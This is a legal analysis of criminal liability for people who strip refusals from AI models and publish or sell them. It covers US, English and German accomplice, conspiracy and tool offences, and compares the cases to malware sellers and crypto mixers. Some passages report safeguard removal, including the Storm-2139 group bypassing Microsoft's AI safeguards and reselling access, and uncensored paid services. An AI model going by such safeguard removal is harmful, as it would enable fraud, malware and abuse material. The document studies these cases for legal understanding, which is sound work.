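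The defence can reply that refusals also block lawful requests. A novelist may want a convincing murderer, and a security tester may want working attack code to use on a client's network with permission. Some of the "unsafe" requests in Sokhansanj's comparison would be lawful in the United States, and most of the services that Lin and colleagues traced offered sexual role-play, much of which is legal between adults. People may therefore remove refusals for many purposes, and a jury cannot tell from the modification which one the releaser had. The gun manufacturers won on almost the same point about their rifles.

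The reply is good, but it is weaker for a releaser who removes all of a model's refusals. The Palo Alto start-up that Wright describes still blocks some harmful text. A releaser who wanted only security research or dark fiction could also have kept some refusals, though this takes more skill than removing them all. A releaser who didn't try has arguably taken a larger risk than the stated purpose required. That is an argument that the releaser was reckless, but recklessness is not enough to make someone an accomplice under federal law.

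The details of the modification may be better evidence of purpose than the fact that the releaser made it. A releaser who removed refusals only for requests about stealing passwords would have a hard time explaining the choice. The training data, the model's name and the releaser's answers to users' questions could also help show purpose. Removing refusals alone proves that the releaser acted, and probably that they foresaw some misuse, but under Hand's test the prosecutor would still have to prove that they wanted it.

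### Conspiracy

A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. Prosecutors like the charge because the planned crime doesn't have to happen. Under the general federal statute, one conspirator must take a step to carry out the plan, but the step can be small and lawful. Some specific statutes, including the one for wire fraud conspiracies, don't require any step. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator can also be guilty of other reasonably foreseeable crimes that the partners commit to advance the plan.

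To be guilty of conspiracy, the accused must knowingly join an agreement and intend the crime. Selling something to a criminal is not an agreement to commit the buyer's crime, which is why the sugar suppliers in *Falcone* were not liable. A long relationship with discounts, advice and a shared interest in the outcome can show an unspoken agreement, as in *Direct Sales*. A releaser who posts a file for strangers has made no agreement with them. Two people who build a specialised model together so that somebody can carry out an attack may have conspired with each other, even if nobody ever uses it.

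### Where less than purpose is enough

Some other laws set the threshold lower.

| Rule | What the accused must intend or believe | Does the later crime have to happen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal aiding and abetting | Intends the crime to succeed | Yes, or an attempt |
| New York criminal facilitation | Believes it probable that they are helping a person who intends to commit a crime | Yes, and it must be a felony |
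| English accomplice liability | Intends to assist or encourage the crime | Yes, or an attempt |
| UK Serious Crime Act 2007, section 44 | Intends to encourage or assist an offence | No |
| Same Act, sections 45 and 46 | Believes that someone will commit an offence (45), or one of several (46), and that their act will help or encourage it | No |
| German assistance | Foresees the crime as possible and accepts it | Yes, or a punishable attempt |

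New York created its facilitation offence for people who knowingly help a criminal without sharing the criminal's purpose. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, but facilitating one of the gravest felonies, such as murder, is a felony with a maximum sentence of fifteen years. The gun-shop owner from the *Rosemond* footnote would probably be guilty in New York. A case against a releaser is harder because the statute refers to aid to "a person" who intends to commit a crime. The natural reading seems to require a belief about a particular person, and a hobbyist may be sure that one of fifty thousand downloaders is a fraudster without thinking it probable that any particular one is.

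In England, the Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016) made it harder to convict someone as an accomplice. Jogee had encouraged a friend who then stabbed a man to death. Since 1985, courts had allowed a murder conviction if the accused, while taking part in one crime, foresaw that a partner might commit murder. The Supreme Court held that this rule was a mistake and that foresight is only evidence of intent to assist. English law still doesn't require the accomplice to want the crime. The court repeated an earlier judge's example of a man who sells a gun for use in a murder and cares only about the profit. He can be an accomplice in England, but it is uncertain whether he would be one under US federal law.

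Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 go further because they apply even if nobody commits the crime that the accused helped or encouraged. Section 46 is the most relevant to releasers, since it covers a person who expects their act to help with one of several crimes without knowing which. In *R v Sadique* (2013) the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of a man who supplied cutting agents, which drug dealers mix into drugs such as cocaine. The accused must believe that somebody will commit an offence, so suspecting that somebody might is not enough. Acting reasonably is a defence, but the accused has to prove it. In deciding whether the act was reasonable, the court considers how serious the expected crime was and what purpose the accused claims to have had. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the expected crime.

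German law is the only one of these under which lawyers have analysed AI publishers' liability in detail. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed scenarios in which a user generates realistic abuse images with a model that someone else published, then settled their differences. The user is the main offender, but the publisher may be guilty of assistance if they recognised and accepted the risk.

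The German analysis is strict about open-weight models. If a third party modifies a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further from the crime. Publishing without state-of-the-art safeguards may show the publisher consciously accepted the risk. Terms of use that forbid abuse images do not protect the publisher, and may be evidence that they foresaw such images. In *Cox*, by contrast, the company's warnings to customers counted in its favour. The German analysis also covers academics who publish model weights. Hosting a model abroad is no protection, because German courts can try this type of offence wherever it takes place.

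Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would judge a downloadable model's safeguards at the time of each download, so an old file would look worse every year. This seems to conflict with the principle that the mental state must accompany the act, unless leaving the file online is itself an offence. "Whoever modified it last" is also unclear when the last person only compressed the file. The study's analysis is based on what each person contributed to the crime, and on that approach the person who removed the safeguards should matter more than someone who only repackaged the file.

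The study covers only child sexual abuse images, and the results might be different for fraud or malware. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has limited accomplice liability for everyday professional conduct. A helper who merely thinks a crime possible is normally not liable, unless the risk was so high that the helper in effect chose to support someone evidently inclined to crime. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues do not discuss this limit, which a defence lawyer would raise first. They knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. Their closest historical example is the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary, whom a Munich court sentenced to two years on probation in 1998 because customers of the internet provider had accessed abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

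### The hobbyist, the seller and the specialist

In the hobbyist release, the model helped the fraudster commit the fraud, even though the fraudster used a repackaged copy. The hobbyist lacked the intent required for federal accomplice liability, because they did not want the fraud and gained nothing from it. Peoni knew more than the hobbyist did and still won his appeal. New York's facilitation offence probably does not apply either, because the hobbyist did not have a particular person in mind.

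The hobbyist is at greater legal risk in England. Sections 45 and 46 cover people who believe that an offence will take place with their help, and someone who assumes that strangers will use a model for fraud comes close to that belief. The outcome might depend on whether a jury accepts that publishing the model for research and fiction was reasonable. In Germany it would depend on whether the hobbyist accepted the misuse or honestly trusted that it would not happen, and on whether a court treats posting a model as everyday conduct.

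Prosecutors have the strongest case against the seller of the paid service, because the seller courted and advised criminal customers much as Direct Sales and Backpage did. They would do best to focus on one customer and one theft, and to present the subscription, the conversation and the seller's answer together. A charge of helping criminals in general would invite the objection that defeated Mexico's lawsuit. A case based on a customer who never contacted the seller would be harder, although the advertisement may be enough if the customer signed up because of it. If the seller gave a customer continuing advice on a scheme, a conspiracy charge would also fit.

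Nobody has yet used the specialised model in an attack, so its releaser cannot be an accomplice under federal law. The releaser also worked alone, so there was no conspiracy. Some states might allow a charge of attempt, since the Model Penal Code treats conduct designed to aid a crime as an attempt even if the crime never takes place. A German charge of assistance would fail because there is no main offence. Section 44 of the English Act fits best, because it does not require an attack and the releaser stated the model's purpose in a note posted with the weights. The prosecutor would still have to show that the release was capable of encouraging or assisting an attack, which would be harder if the model turned out to be no better than the original.

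If an attack followed, the note would be strong evidence in an American court that the releaser wanted it. The defence would argue that wanting someone to carry out an attack is different from joining a particular person's plan. American courts have rarely had to decide whether a supplier can be an accomplice to a stranger, and they might not do so until after people had died.

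## Is making or supplying the tool itself a crime?

The person who released the specialised model could be guilty of a tool offence even though nobody has yet used the model in an attack. Criminal law has long included such offences for burglars' tools and counterfeiters' printing plates, and since about 2000 many legislatures have created them for software.

When the German government proposed a hacking-tool offence in 2006, it argued that people could download hacking programs almost anonymously and use them easily, so the state could fight the danger effectively only by punishing distribution, according to a summary by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2009). The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, traces the British offence to a market in malware and "hacker tools". Both reasons apply to modified models. Under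 a tool offence, the prosecutor also does not have to prove what a stranger did with the model.

Criminalizing the making or supply of a tool has the drawback of punishing people before anyone has suffered harm, and most tools have lawful uses. Legislatures address this by defining the tool narrowly, requiring a guilty mental state, or both. That choice largely determines whether a law covers someone who releases a modified AI model.

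### What the laws cover

| Law | Which tools | What the accused must know or intend | Longest sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, Article 6 | Devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, interception, or damaging data or systems | Intends that someone use the tool for such a crime | Each country decides |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(1) | Any article | Intends it for a hacking offence | Two years |
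| Same Act, section 3A(2) (supply only) | Any article | Believes that someone is likely to use it for a hacking offence | Two years |
| UK Fraud Act, section 7 | Any article | Knows its design is for fraud, or intends it for fraud | Ten years |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is a computer crime | Expects such a crime and accepts it | Two years |
| US interception-device ban, 18 U.S.C. § 2512 | Devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secret interception | Knows, or has reason to know, that the design does this | Five years |
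| US copy-protection law, 17 U.S.C. §§ 1201 and 1204 | Tools primarily designed to defeat copy protection, with little other commercial use, or marketed for defeating it | Acts wilfully and for commercial or financial gain | Five years for a first offence |

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a treaty, obliges member countries to create an offence but does not itself make anyone criminally liable. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) describes the word "primarily" as a reasonable compromise that would usually exclude dual-use devices. The United States joined the treaty but reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to programs for damaging data or disrupting systems. It has no general offence of selling hacking software, so federal prosecutors have had to use the interception statute or charge sellers over their customers' crimes.

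Germany's section 202c has produced the most useful ruling for releasers. One of the people who challenged it was a computer science professor who let anyone download security analysis tools from his website, including some he had written or modified himself. He warned students not to hack with them, but he assumed that a few did and had heard of cases. He feared that supplying the tools made him a criminal.

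The BVerfG refused to hear the challenge because the law did not cover him. The law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for a computer crime, and only if that intention is visible from outside. The intention might show in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal uses. It is not enough that a program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. The court left the details to the ordinary criminal courts.

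The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, had told the court that a program has no definite purpose apart from the context in which people use it. A German computer science society made much the same point. The court responded by looking at the developer's intention. That test works reasonably well for a virus but less well for a general-purpose model, because the person who removed the refusals may have had several intentions or none in particular.

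Under British law, liability depends almost entirely on the accused's state of mind. Section 3A (*Computer misuse offences*, on the official legislation site) covers any article, including "any program or data held in electronic form". A person who supplies one commits an offence if they believe it is likely to help someone commit a hacking offence, even if they would prefer that nobody did. Parliament did not define "likely". According to *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the Home Office suggested a 50% test while the bill was in Parliament, but the guidance for prosecutors left it out.

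That guidance requires belief, not mere suspicion. Under it, prosecutors should consider whether the article was developed solely for hacking, how widely people use it for lawful purposes, and whether it is sold through legitimate channels. They should also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, for example by circulating it to vetted security professionals instead of posting it openly, as anyone who releases a model on a public platform does.

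The wording of section 3A also does not make clear whether misuse must be likely for the model as a whole or for each copy. Suppose fifty thousand people download a model and fifty use it for hacking. Somebody was almost certain to misuse the model, but the chance that any given copy would help a hacker was one in a thousand. A releaser who foresaw this is probably guilty if the "article" is the model, and probably not if each copy is a separate article.

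The US interception statute sets a low bar for mental state. Under the official text on govinfo, "having reason to know" what a device is designed for is enough. The statute's description of the device is stricter. A passage from an earlier case, quoted in *United States v. Herring* (on OpenJurist), explains that Congress deliberately excluded equipment designed for ordinary uses, even if people could also spy with it.

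### Who prosecutors have convicted, and of what

Seven prosecutions show how these laws work against people who write and sell software. Only three of the accused were convicted of a tool offence, and two of them also admitted an offence tied to other people's crimes.

| Accused and tool | Main charges at the end of the case | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ElcomSoft (e-book software) | Tool offence: selling a program that defeats copy protection | Acquitted, 2002 |
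| Alex Yücel (Blackshades) | Distributing malicious software, which requires damage to a computer | 57 months in prison |
| Taylor Huddleston (NanoCore) | Aiding and abetting buyers' computer intrusions | 33 months in prison |
| Colton Grubbs (LuminosityLink) | Conspiracy to access computers unlawfully, and money-laundering conspiracy | 30 months in prison |
| Marcus Hutchins (Kronos) | Conspiracy, and a tool offence: advertising an interception device | Time served and a year's supervised release |
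| Ollie Holman (phishing kits) | Tool offence: supplying articles for fraud, and encouraging or assisting offences | Seven years in prison |
| Bryan Fleming (pcTattletale) | Tool offence: making and selling an interception device | $5,000 fine and supervised release |

Blackshades, NanoCore and LuminosityLink were remote access tools, programs that let one person control another's computer. IT departments use such tools lawfully every day, so the prosecutions depended on how the sellers behaved.

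Yücel's organisation sold Blackshades for about $40 to thousands of customers, who infected more than half a million computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware That Enabled Users Around The World* describes staff he paid to advertise on hackers' forums and support customers. The program included "spreaders", which used one victim's accounts to send infected links to others, a feature an IT department would probably not want. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015) gives the charge as distribution of malicious software. Despite the charge's name, the underlying statute punishes sending a program that damages a computer, so the victims' infected machines were part of the crime.

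Huddleston promoted NanoCore on a hacking forum between 2012 and 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *What is NanoCore?* (2018). He also ran licensing software through which another man distributed malware to 3,000 people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) reports that he admitted in his plea that he intended his products for malicious use. That admission established the intent that accomplice liability requires.

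Grubbs is the closest of the three to a releaser who posts a disclaimer, because he marketed LuminosityLink as a legitimate administration tool, as Sophos noted. That description did not help him when his own messages contradicted it. He sold the tool to more than 6,000 people, knowing that some would use it on victims, and offered help with computer break-ins through forum posts and group chats, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*.

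Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous for stopping the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017. Prosecutors charged him over Kronos, malware for stealing banking details, which he had written years earlier. The indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017) described an advertisement on AlphaBay, a criminal marketplace, and a sale for about $2,000 in digital currency. His lawyers argued that software was not a "device" under the interception statute. The judge disagreed because most courts that had considered the question accepted that software could be one (quoted in emptywheel, *MalwareTech’s Judge Seems More Sympathetic to Hutchins about the Intent of Prosecution*). Under the *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), Hutchins admitted two counts and the government agreed to drop the other eight. KrebsOnSecurity (2019), a security news site, reported that the judge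 considered his role in stopping WannaCry far more consequential than the malware.

Fleming's case shows that supplying a spying tool can be a crime under the interception statute, even without proof that any particular buyer spied on anyone. His program recorded everything on a victim's device, and he advertised it to people who wanted to spy on a spouse or partner. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reported that an undercover agent posed as a marketing affiliate and a customer. Fleming's 2026 sentence included no prison time beyond one day already served, according to The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. The previous such conviction, over an app called StealthGenie, also ended without prison.

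British fraud cases have ended in much longer sentences. Holman, a student, sold 1,052 phishing kits, sets of fake web pages that imitated 69 banks and other organisations. The Crown Prosecution Service's *University student who sold phishing kits to fraudsters jailed* (2025) puts the losses at £100 million or more. Holman advised buyers on Telegram and continued to support the kits there after his first arrest. He was sentenced to seven years after admitting two counts of making or supplying articles for use in fraud and one of encouraging or assisting offences, so the sentence cannot be attributed to the tool offence alone.

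Most of the evidence of intent in these cases came from marketing and customer support. Every convicted defendant took money. All of them pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the tool met a statutory definition. None of the cases involved a person who posted software for free and never spoke to the users.

ElcomSoft, a Russian company, is the only defendant in the table that went to trial, and it was acquitted. It sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books, which buyers could use to make backups or illegal copies. The FBI arrested one of its programmers, Dmitry Sklyarov, in Las Vegas in 2001 after he spoke at a hackers' conference. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him if he testified, and tried the company instead. The program was lawful in Russia. Jurors said afterwards that they thought the product was illegal but were not convinced that the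 company had meant to break the law. US law requires wilfulness for a conviction over tools that bypass copy protection, and that requirement decided the case.

### Does a modified model meet the definitions?

A court would first have to decide whether the offence covers a file of model weights. In Britain it clearly does, since section 3A covers data. The German offence covers only "computer programs". A defence lawyer could argue that weights are not a program because they are numbers that do nothing until separate software runs them, and the German constitution forbids judges to stretch a criminal statute beyond its wording. A prosecutor might answer that the weights determine what the software does. No German court seems to have decided the point.

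The harder issue is whether the tool is designed "primarily" for crime. The original developer's innocent purpose does not protect the releaser, because Article 6 includes tools that someone has "adapted", and the BVerfG also referred to modified programs. American courts have dealt with a similar issue involving satellite television equipment. In the Fifth Circuit's *U.S. v. Harrell*, the defendant had received probation and a $3,000 fine after an investigation into illegally modified receiving equipment. The federal appeals courts that considered such cases in the early 1990s mostly accepted that the interception statute covered the altered boxes, although the original boxes were lawful.

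The comparison fails because a modified satellite box did only one new thing, showing channels the viewer had not paid for, whereas a model without refusals does many, of which writing malware is only one. Far more of the services that Lin and colleagues traced to uncensored models offered sexual role-play than help with hacking, so it would be difficult to call removing refusals in general "primarily" an adaptation for hacking. It would be easier to say this of a model trained on malware and given a criminal-sounding name, because its training data and name are the kind of outward evidence that the German court asked for.

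A legislator may find this test unsatisfactory because it depends on what a tool is mostly for and ignores how harmful its worst use is. A model that almost everybody uses for fiction but a few people use to attack hospitals would pass. The British offence can cover supplying that model, but only based on what the supplier believed, so a supplier who thought about misuse is at greater risk of liability than one who never did.

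Prosecutors might also try the copy-protection law, arguing that refusals are a protection measure and the releaser has defeated it, but this theory is weak. The law protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work or limit its copying. Refusals do neither for the weights, which anyone can download and read. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a check inside a printer did not control access to the printer's software, because any owner of the printer could read the software directly. Many open-weight models also have licences that allow modification, and a person who has the copyright owner's permission is not circumventing anything. The theory might be stronger if a developer trained a model not to reproduce song lyrics or books, because removing that restraint looks more like defeating a limit on copying. Even then, a prosecutor would need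 to prove that the releaser acted wilfully and for gain.

The US Copyright Office considered a related question in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption to test the safeguards of generative AI. It declined to recommend one, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the copy-protection law. Removing a model's refusals isn't ordinary hacking either, because hacking offences require unauthorised access to a computer or protected data, and the releaser changed a copy that the developer had given away.

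### Exemptions for security testing

Security testers need hacking tools, including tools that criminals wrote. Article 6(2) of the Budapest Convention therefore exempts people from criminal liability if they make or supply a tool for authorised testing or to protect a computer system.

German law reaches the same result through the mental state requirement. Another challenger of section 202c worked for a company that tested clients' networks and sometimes obtained malware from dubious internet forums. The BVerfG accepted that this malware might well fall within the statute. But the company attacked only networks whose owners had agreed, so it was not preparing a crime and could lawfully obtain the programs and share them internally. The court was prepared to allow this even if other visitors to the forum obviously had worse intentions.

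Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no express exemption for testers, so they have to rely on lacking the necessary intent or belief and on prosecutors' discretion. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Act, argued in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in the law would give researchers enough protection.

The American exemptions are narrow. The interception statute (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 2512*) exempts communications companies acting in the normal course of business, and government agencies and their contractors. It also lets sellers advertise solely to those authorised buyers, but it has no exemption for independent researchers. The copy-protection law does exempt security testing, including making tools solely for that purpose, if the computer's owner has given permission.

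These exemptions mostly protect people who know who will use the tool and have permission to test. Someone who posts weights publicly doesn't know who the users will be or whose systems those users will attack. The German professor also posted his tools publicly, but he was safe because they fell outside the definition. For open publication, a narrow definition of the tool therefore matters more than an exemption for testing.

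### Applying the tool offences to the three releases

The hobbyist would probably escape all of these laws except perhaps section 3A(2). In Germany the hobbyist is in nearly the same position as the professor, because both offered a general-purpose tool for open download with a warning they assumed a few people would ignore. In Britain the fraudster's scam messages would not help prove a section 3A offence, which concerns hacking, not fraud. The Fraud Act requires that the supplier know the model is designed for fraud or intend that someone use it for fraud, and the hobbyist did neither. A charge under section 3A(2) would depend on whether the hobbyist believed the model was likely to be used for hacking, and the meaning of "likely" is unsettled.

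The seller of the paid service is at much greater risk, mainly in Britain. The advertisements promise help with fraud, which is good evidence of intent under the Fraud Act, and the Act's "articles" need not be files that customers keep. Zak Coyne ran an online phishing service for criminals, and Tejay Fletcher ran one that disguised their telephone numbers. Both pleaded guilty to making or supplying articles for use in fraud, along with other offences. Coyne received eight and a half years (Crown Prosecution Service, 2025) and Fletcher thirteen years and four months (Crown Prosecution Service, 2023). In Germany the advertisements would also be outward evidence of criminal purpose, if a court accepts the model as a program. An American prosecutor would probably follow the cases of Huddleston and Grubbs and charge the seller as an accomplice or conspirator in customers' crimes. The interception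 statute would apply only if the service supplied something like spyware.

The specialised model has the clearest criminal purpose of the three, but none of the laws in the table covers it, because they deal with hacking, interception, fraud and copying. The federal biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. § 175, makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign state or an organisation to do so. Model weights are none of these things, and the releaser posted them for strangers without knowing whether any organisation would take them. A separate federal offence of distributing information about how to make weapons of mass destruction comes closer, but a defendant would argue that it punishes speech.

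## Did the person publish a model or run a service?

The case against the seller of the paid service rests mostly on the seller's advertising, answering customers and collecting fees once the model was running. The hobbyist did nothing after the upload. This difference has mattered in several prosecutions over software, especially those of people who built tools for hiding where cryptocurrency came from.

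### One act or many

Posting a model's weights once is a single act, and a jury has to judge what the person knew and wanted on the day of the upload. Afterwards, the person usually can't see who is using the model, earns nothing from its use, and can't stop it.

Someone who runs the model on a server keeps acting for as long as the server responds to customers' requests. Complaints, news reports and the customers' own messages add to what the operator knows. An operator who keeps accepting payment from a thief instead of closing the account acts with that knowledge.

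Just Security makes a similar distinction for generative AI. A "creator" builds a model, possibly from an open one. An "operator" also offers it to users through an interface the operator controls, and an "integrator" builds someone else's model into a service. Just Security sees accomplice liability mainly as a risk for operators and integrators, who can watch what users do and change how the model responds. A releaser who only posts weights is a creator.

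Many releasers fall between publishing a model and running a service. They post a new version every month, run a chat group for users, accept donations, or host a free demonstration. Each of these is a separate act, and a jury can judge it by what the releaser knew by then. A prosecutor would therefore do better to examine each act than to classify the releaser as a publisher or an operator.

### The cryptocurrency mixers

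Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, the blockchain, so anyone can trace them. A mixer makes tracing harder by pooling many users' deposits and letting them withdraw to new addresses. Some people use mixers to keep their salaries or donations private, and thieves use them to launder what they steal.

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and a third founder created the mixer Tornado Cash in 2019. It ran on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically, and the founders gave up the power to change them. No employee held customers' money. In these respects Tornado Cash resembles a published model more than a hosted one.

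US prosecutors charged Storm in 2023 with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. According to Law360's *Key Points from DOJ's New DeFi Enforcement Outline* (2025), he argued that he was not responsible for what strangers did with software he could not control. Prosecutors focused on what the founders did control. The Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* reports that the founders paid for infrastructure, promoted the mixer, and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. It also reports that Storm carried on after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, for a theft whose proceeds were passing through the mixer.

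In August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports that the jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges. The statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1960, covers a business that moves money its operator knows came from crime, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Storm wanted anyone to steal. Two months before the trial, they had dropped a different theory under the same statute, about licensing and registration.

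Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him despite the verdict, and prosecutors want to retry him on the two undecided charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Failla moved the retrial to April 26, 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his motion.

The founders of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, were in a much weaker position. Their mobile app offered a mixing service that coordinated batches of bitcoin exchanges among users and charged fees. Prosecutors charged them in April 2024 with money laundering and unlicensed money transmitting. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that knowingly moved criminal proceeds. According to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), Hill recommended the mixer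 on a darknet forum to a user who had asked how to clean "dirty BTC". Rodriguez publicly encouraged the hackers of a social media platform to send their proceeds to Samourai, and in a private message described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000. They also gave up the roughly $6.4 million in fees that Samourai had earned.

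President Trump said in December 2025 that he would look at Rodriguez's case, but he had not pardoned him by September 2026. Trump granted clemency to 63 people on December 3, 2026, and ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026) reported that the White House did not immediately provide a full list.

Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer whose customers handed over their coins, so he could hardly claim to be only a publisher. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the opinion dealt with whether Washington was the right place for the trial and whether the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable. Neither issue helps settle how far a publisher is liable.

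A Dutch court has gone further than any American one. In May 2024 it convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Like Storm, Pertsev argued that the way the software worked made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. According to the court's own summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court replied that he should have built in the ability to act against abuse if he had wanted it. The court also relied on group chats in which he and others discussed stolen cryptocurrency entering the mixer, and on the fact that he kept developing it until his arrest. It concluded that he had accepted the risk of criminal use, and that Tornado Cash was not a legitimate tool that criminals had happened to abuse.

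Pertsev has appealed, and he left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the court treated a neutral tool as the criminal. She also points out that people are still using the smart contracts and asks whether a developer should answer for them forever. DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports the appeal, reports in *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) that the appeal court has not set a hearing date and that the moderator of a 2026 panel hoped for a hearing in 2027.

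The Dutch reasoning does not transfer easily to AI models. The court held that Tornado Cash itself carried out the laundering, because hiding the origin of stolen money is the crime. When a model writes a scam message, no one is defrauded until a person sends the message and takes the money. An image model that produces child sexual abuse material is closer to Tornado Cash, because the output itself is illegal. The remark about building in control is also very broad when taken alone. A publisher of open weights can keep control only by not publishing, so the original developers would be as exposed to liability as the people who remove safeguards. But the finding that Tornado Cash suited criminal use limits the ruling, so it probably would not cover most general-purpose models.

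### "Without ill-intent"

Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, set out the department's position in a speech to a cryptocurrency conference in Wyoming (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse.

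He promised that the department would not approve new charges under the part of § 1960 used against Storm when the software is truly decentralised and only automates transfers between users, and the accused does not have custody and control of users' assets. He said other charges might still be appropriate if there was criminal intent, and that prosecutors would look at everything a person did and every service they provided.

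Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* argued that the speech changed very little, which seems right for someone who releases a modified model. Galeotti's remarks about accomplices restated existing law. His commitment concerned new cases under one financial statute, and the department later sought to retry Storm on the other charges. He also did not say whether a developer who knows about misuse but does not want it has "ill-intent". Many people who release modified models are in that position, and § 1960 itself requires only knowledge. Law360 warns that prosecutors will scrutinize developers who learned of illicit transactions and did nothing.

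A speech is also not a defence in court. A later administration can reverse the policy, and state prosecutors and foreign courts don't have to follow it. The speech may still influence federal prosecutors deciding whether to charge someone for releasing a model, because Galeotti called the law "technology neutral". Just Security interprets the speech as a sign that charges against AI developers are unlikely without clear evidence of criminal intent.

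### Paid access to AI without safeguards

The best-documented case of people selling access to an AI model without its safeguards is a civil one. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 (the name is unrelated to Roman Storm) in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, members collected customers' login credentials that had leaked online, used them to get into Microsoft's AI services, bypassed the safeguards, and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

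Microsoft could sue because the group had broken into accounts on its servers. A seller who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines hasn't broken into any accounts or servers, so the original developer has no similar claim and prosecutors can't bring a hacking charge.

Two services advertised to the public came to light in the summer of 2026. One is Kriminal, which researchers reported in August, and the other is Luciferus, the subscription service that Sophos found on a hacking forum. Markovic reports that the Luciferus seller uses a pseudonym, promises answers "without moral or ethical restrictions", and offers a more expensive tier with a private model trained on the buyer's data for the buyer's project. If a buyer explained a fraud scheme and the seller trained a model for it, the seller would have helped with a particular crime. Mexico's suit against the gun manufacturers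 lacked that kind of specific help.

Markovic also explains why a seller would want an open model. A service that depends on tricking ChatGPT or Claude stops working when the company fixes the weakness, but nobody can fix the weaknesses of a model that the seller holds.

Prosecutors do not appear to have announced charges against anyone in Storm-2139, or against whoever runs Kriminal or Luciferus. One reason may be that the sellers hide their identities and may live in countries that won't extradite them. Another is that US law seems to have no AI equivalent of § 1960, which makes it a crime to run a money-transmitting business while knowing that the money is criminal. To charge someone who runs a chatbot knowing that some customers are criminals, an American prosecutor therefore has to rely on accomplice liability or conspiracy.

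### Is publication worse because nobody can undo it?

So far the distinction favours the publisher, and many people would say that is backwards. Police can end a service in an afternoon by seizing its server, but they can't do anything comparable about a file that thousands of people have copied. People kept using Tornado Cash, for example, while Pertsev was in prison. A service also leaves investigators a central set of records.

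Treating people more leniently when they lack control over a system could encourage them to give up control. Law360 advises cryptocurrency developers to "pursue robust decentralization" because systems that run without human intervention carry less risk of prosecution. That is sensible advice for a lawful business, but if a seller like the one behind Luciferus followed it by posting the model's weights and closing the service, the seller would be less likely to be prosecuted and more people would have the model.

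A service, however, often does more for each criminal. The customer needs little skill and no powerful computer, and can ask the seller for help when something fails. For fraud and ordinary malware, an operator who coaches thieves probably does more damage than someone who publishes one more model. Publishing is more dangerous when the model gives real help with a biological weapon, because a single capable file could be enough to enable an attack, while an operator who monitored requests might notice a dangerous one.

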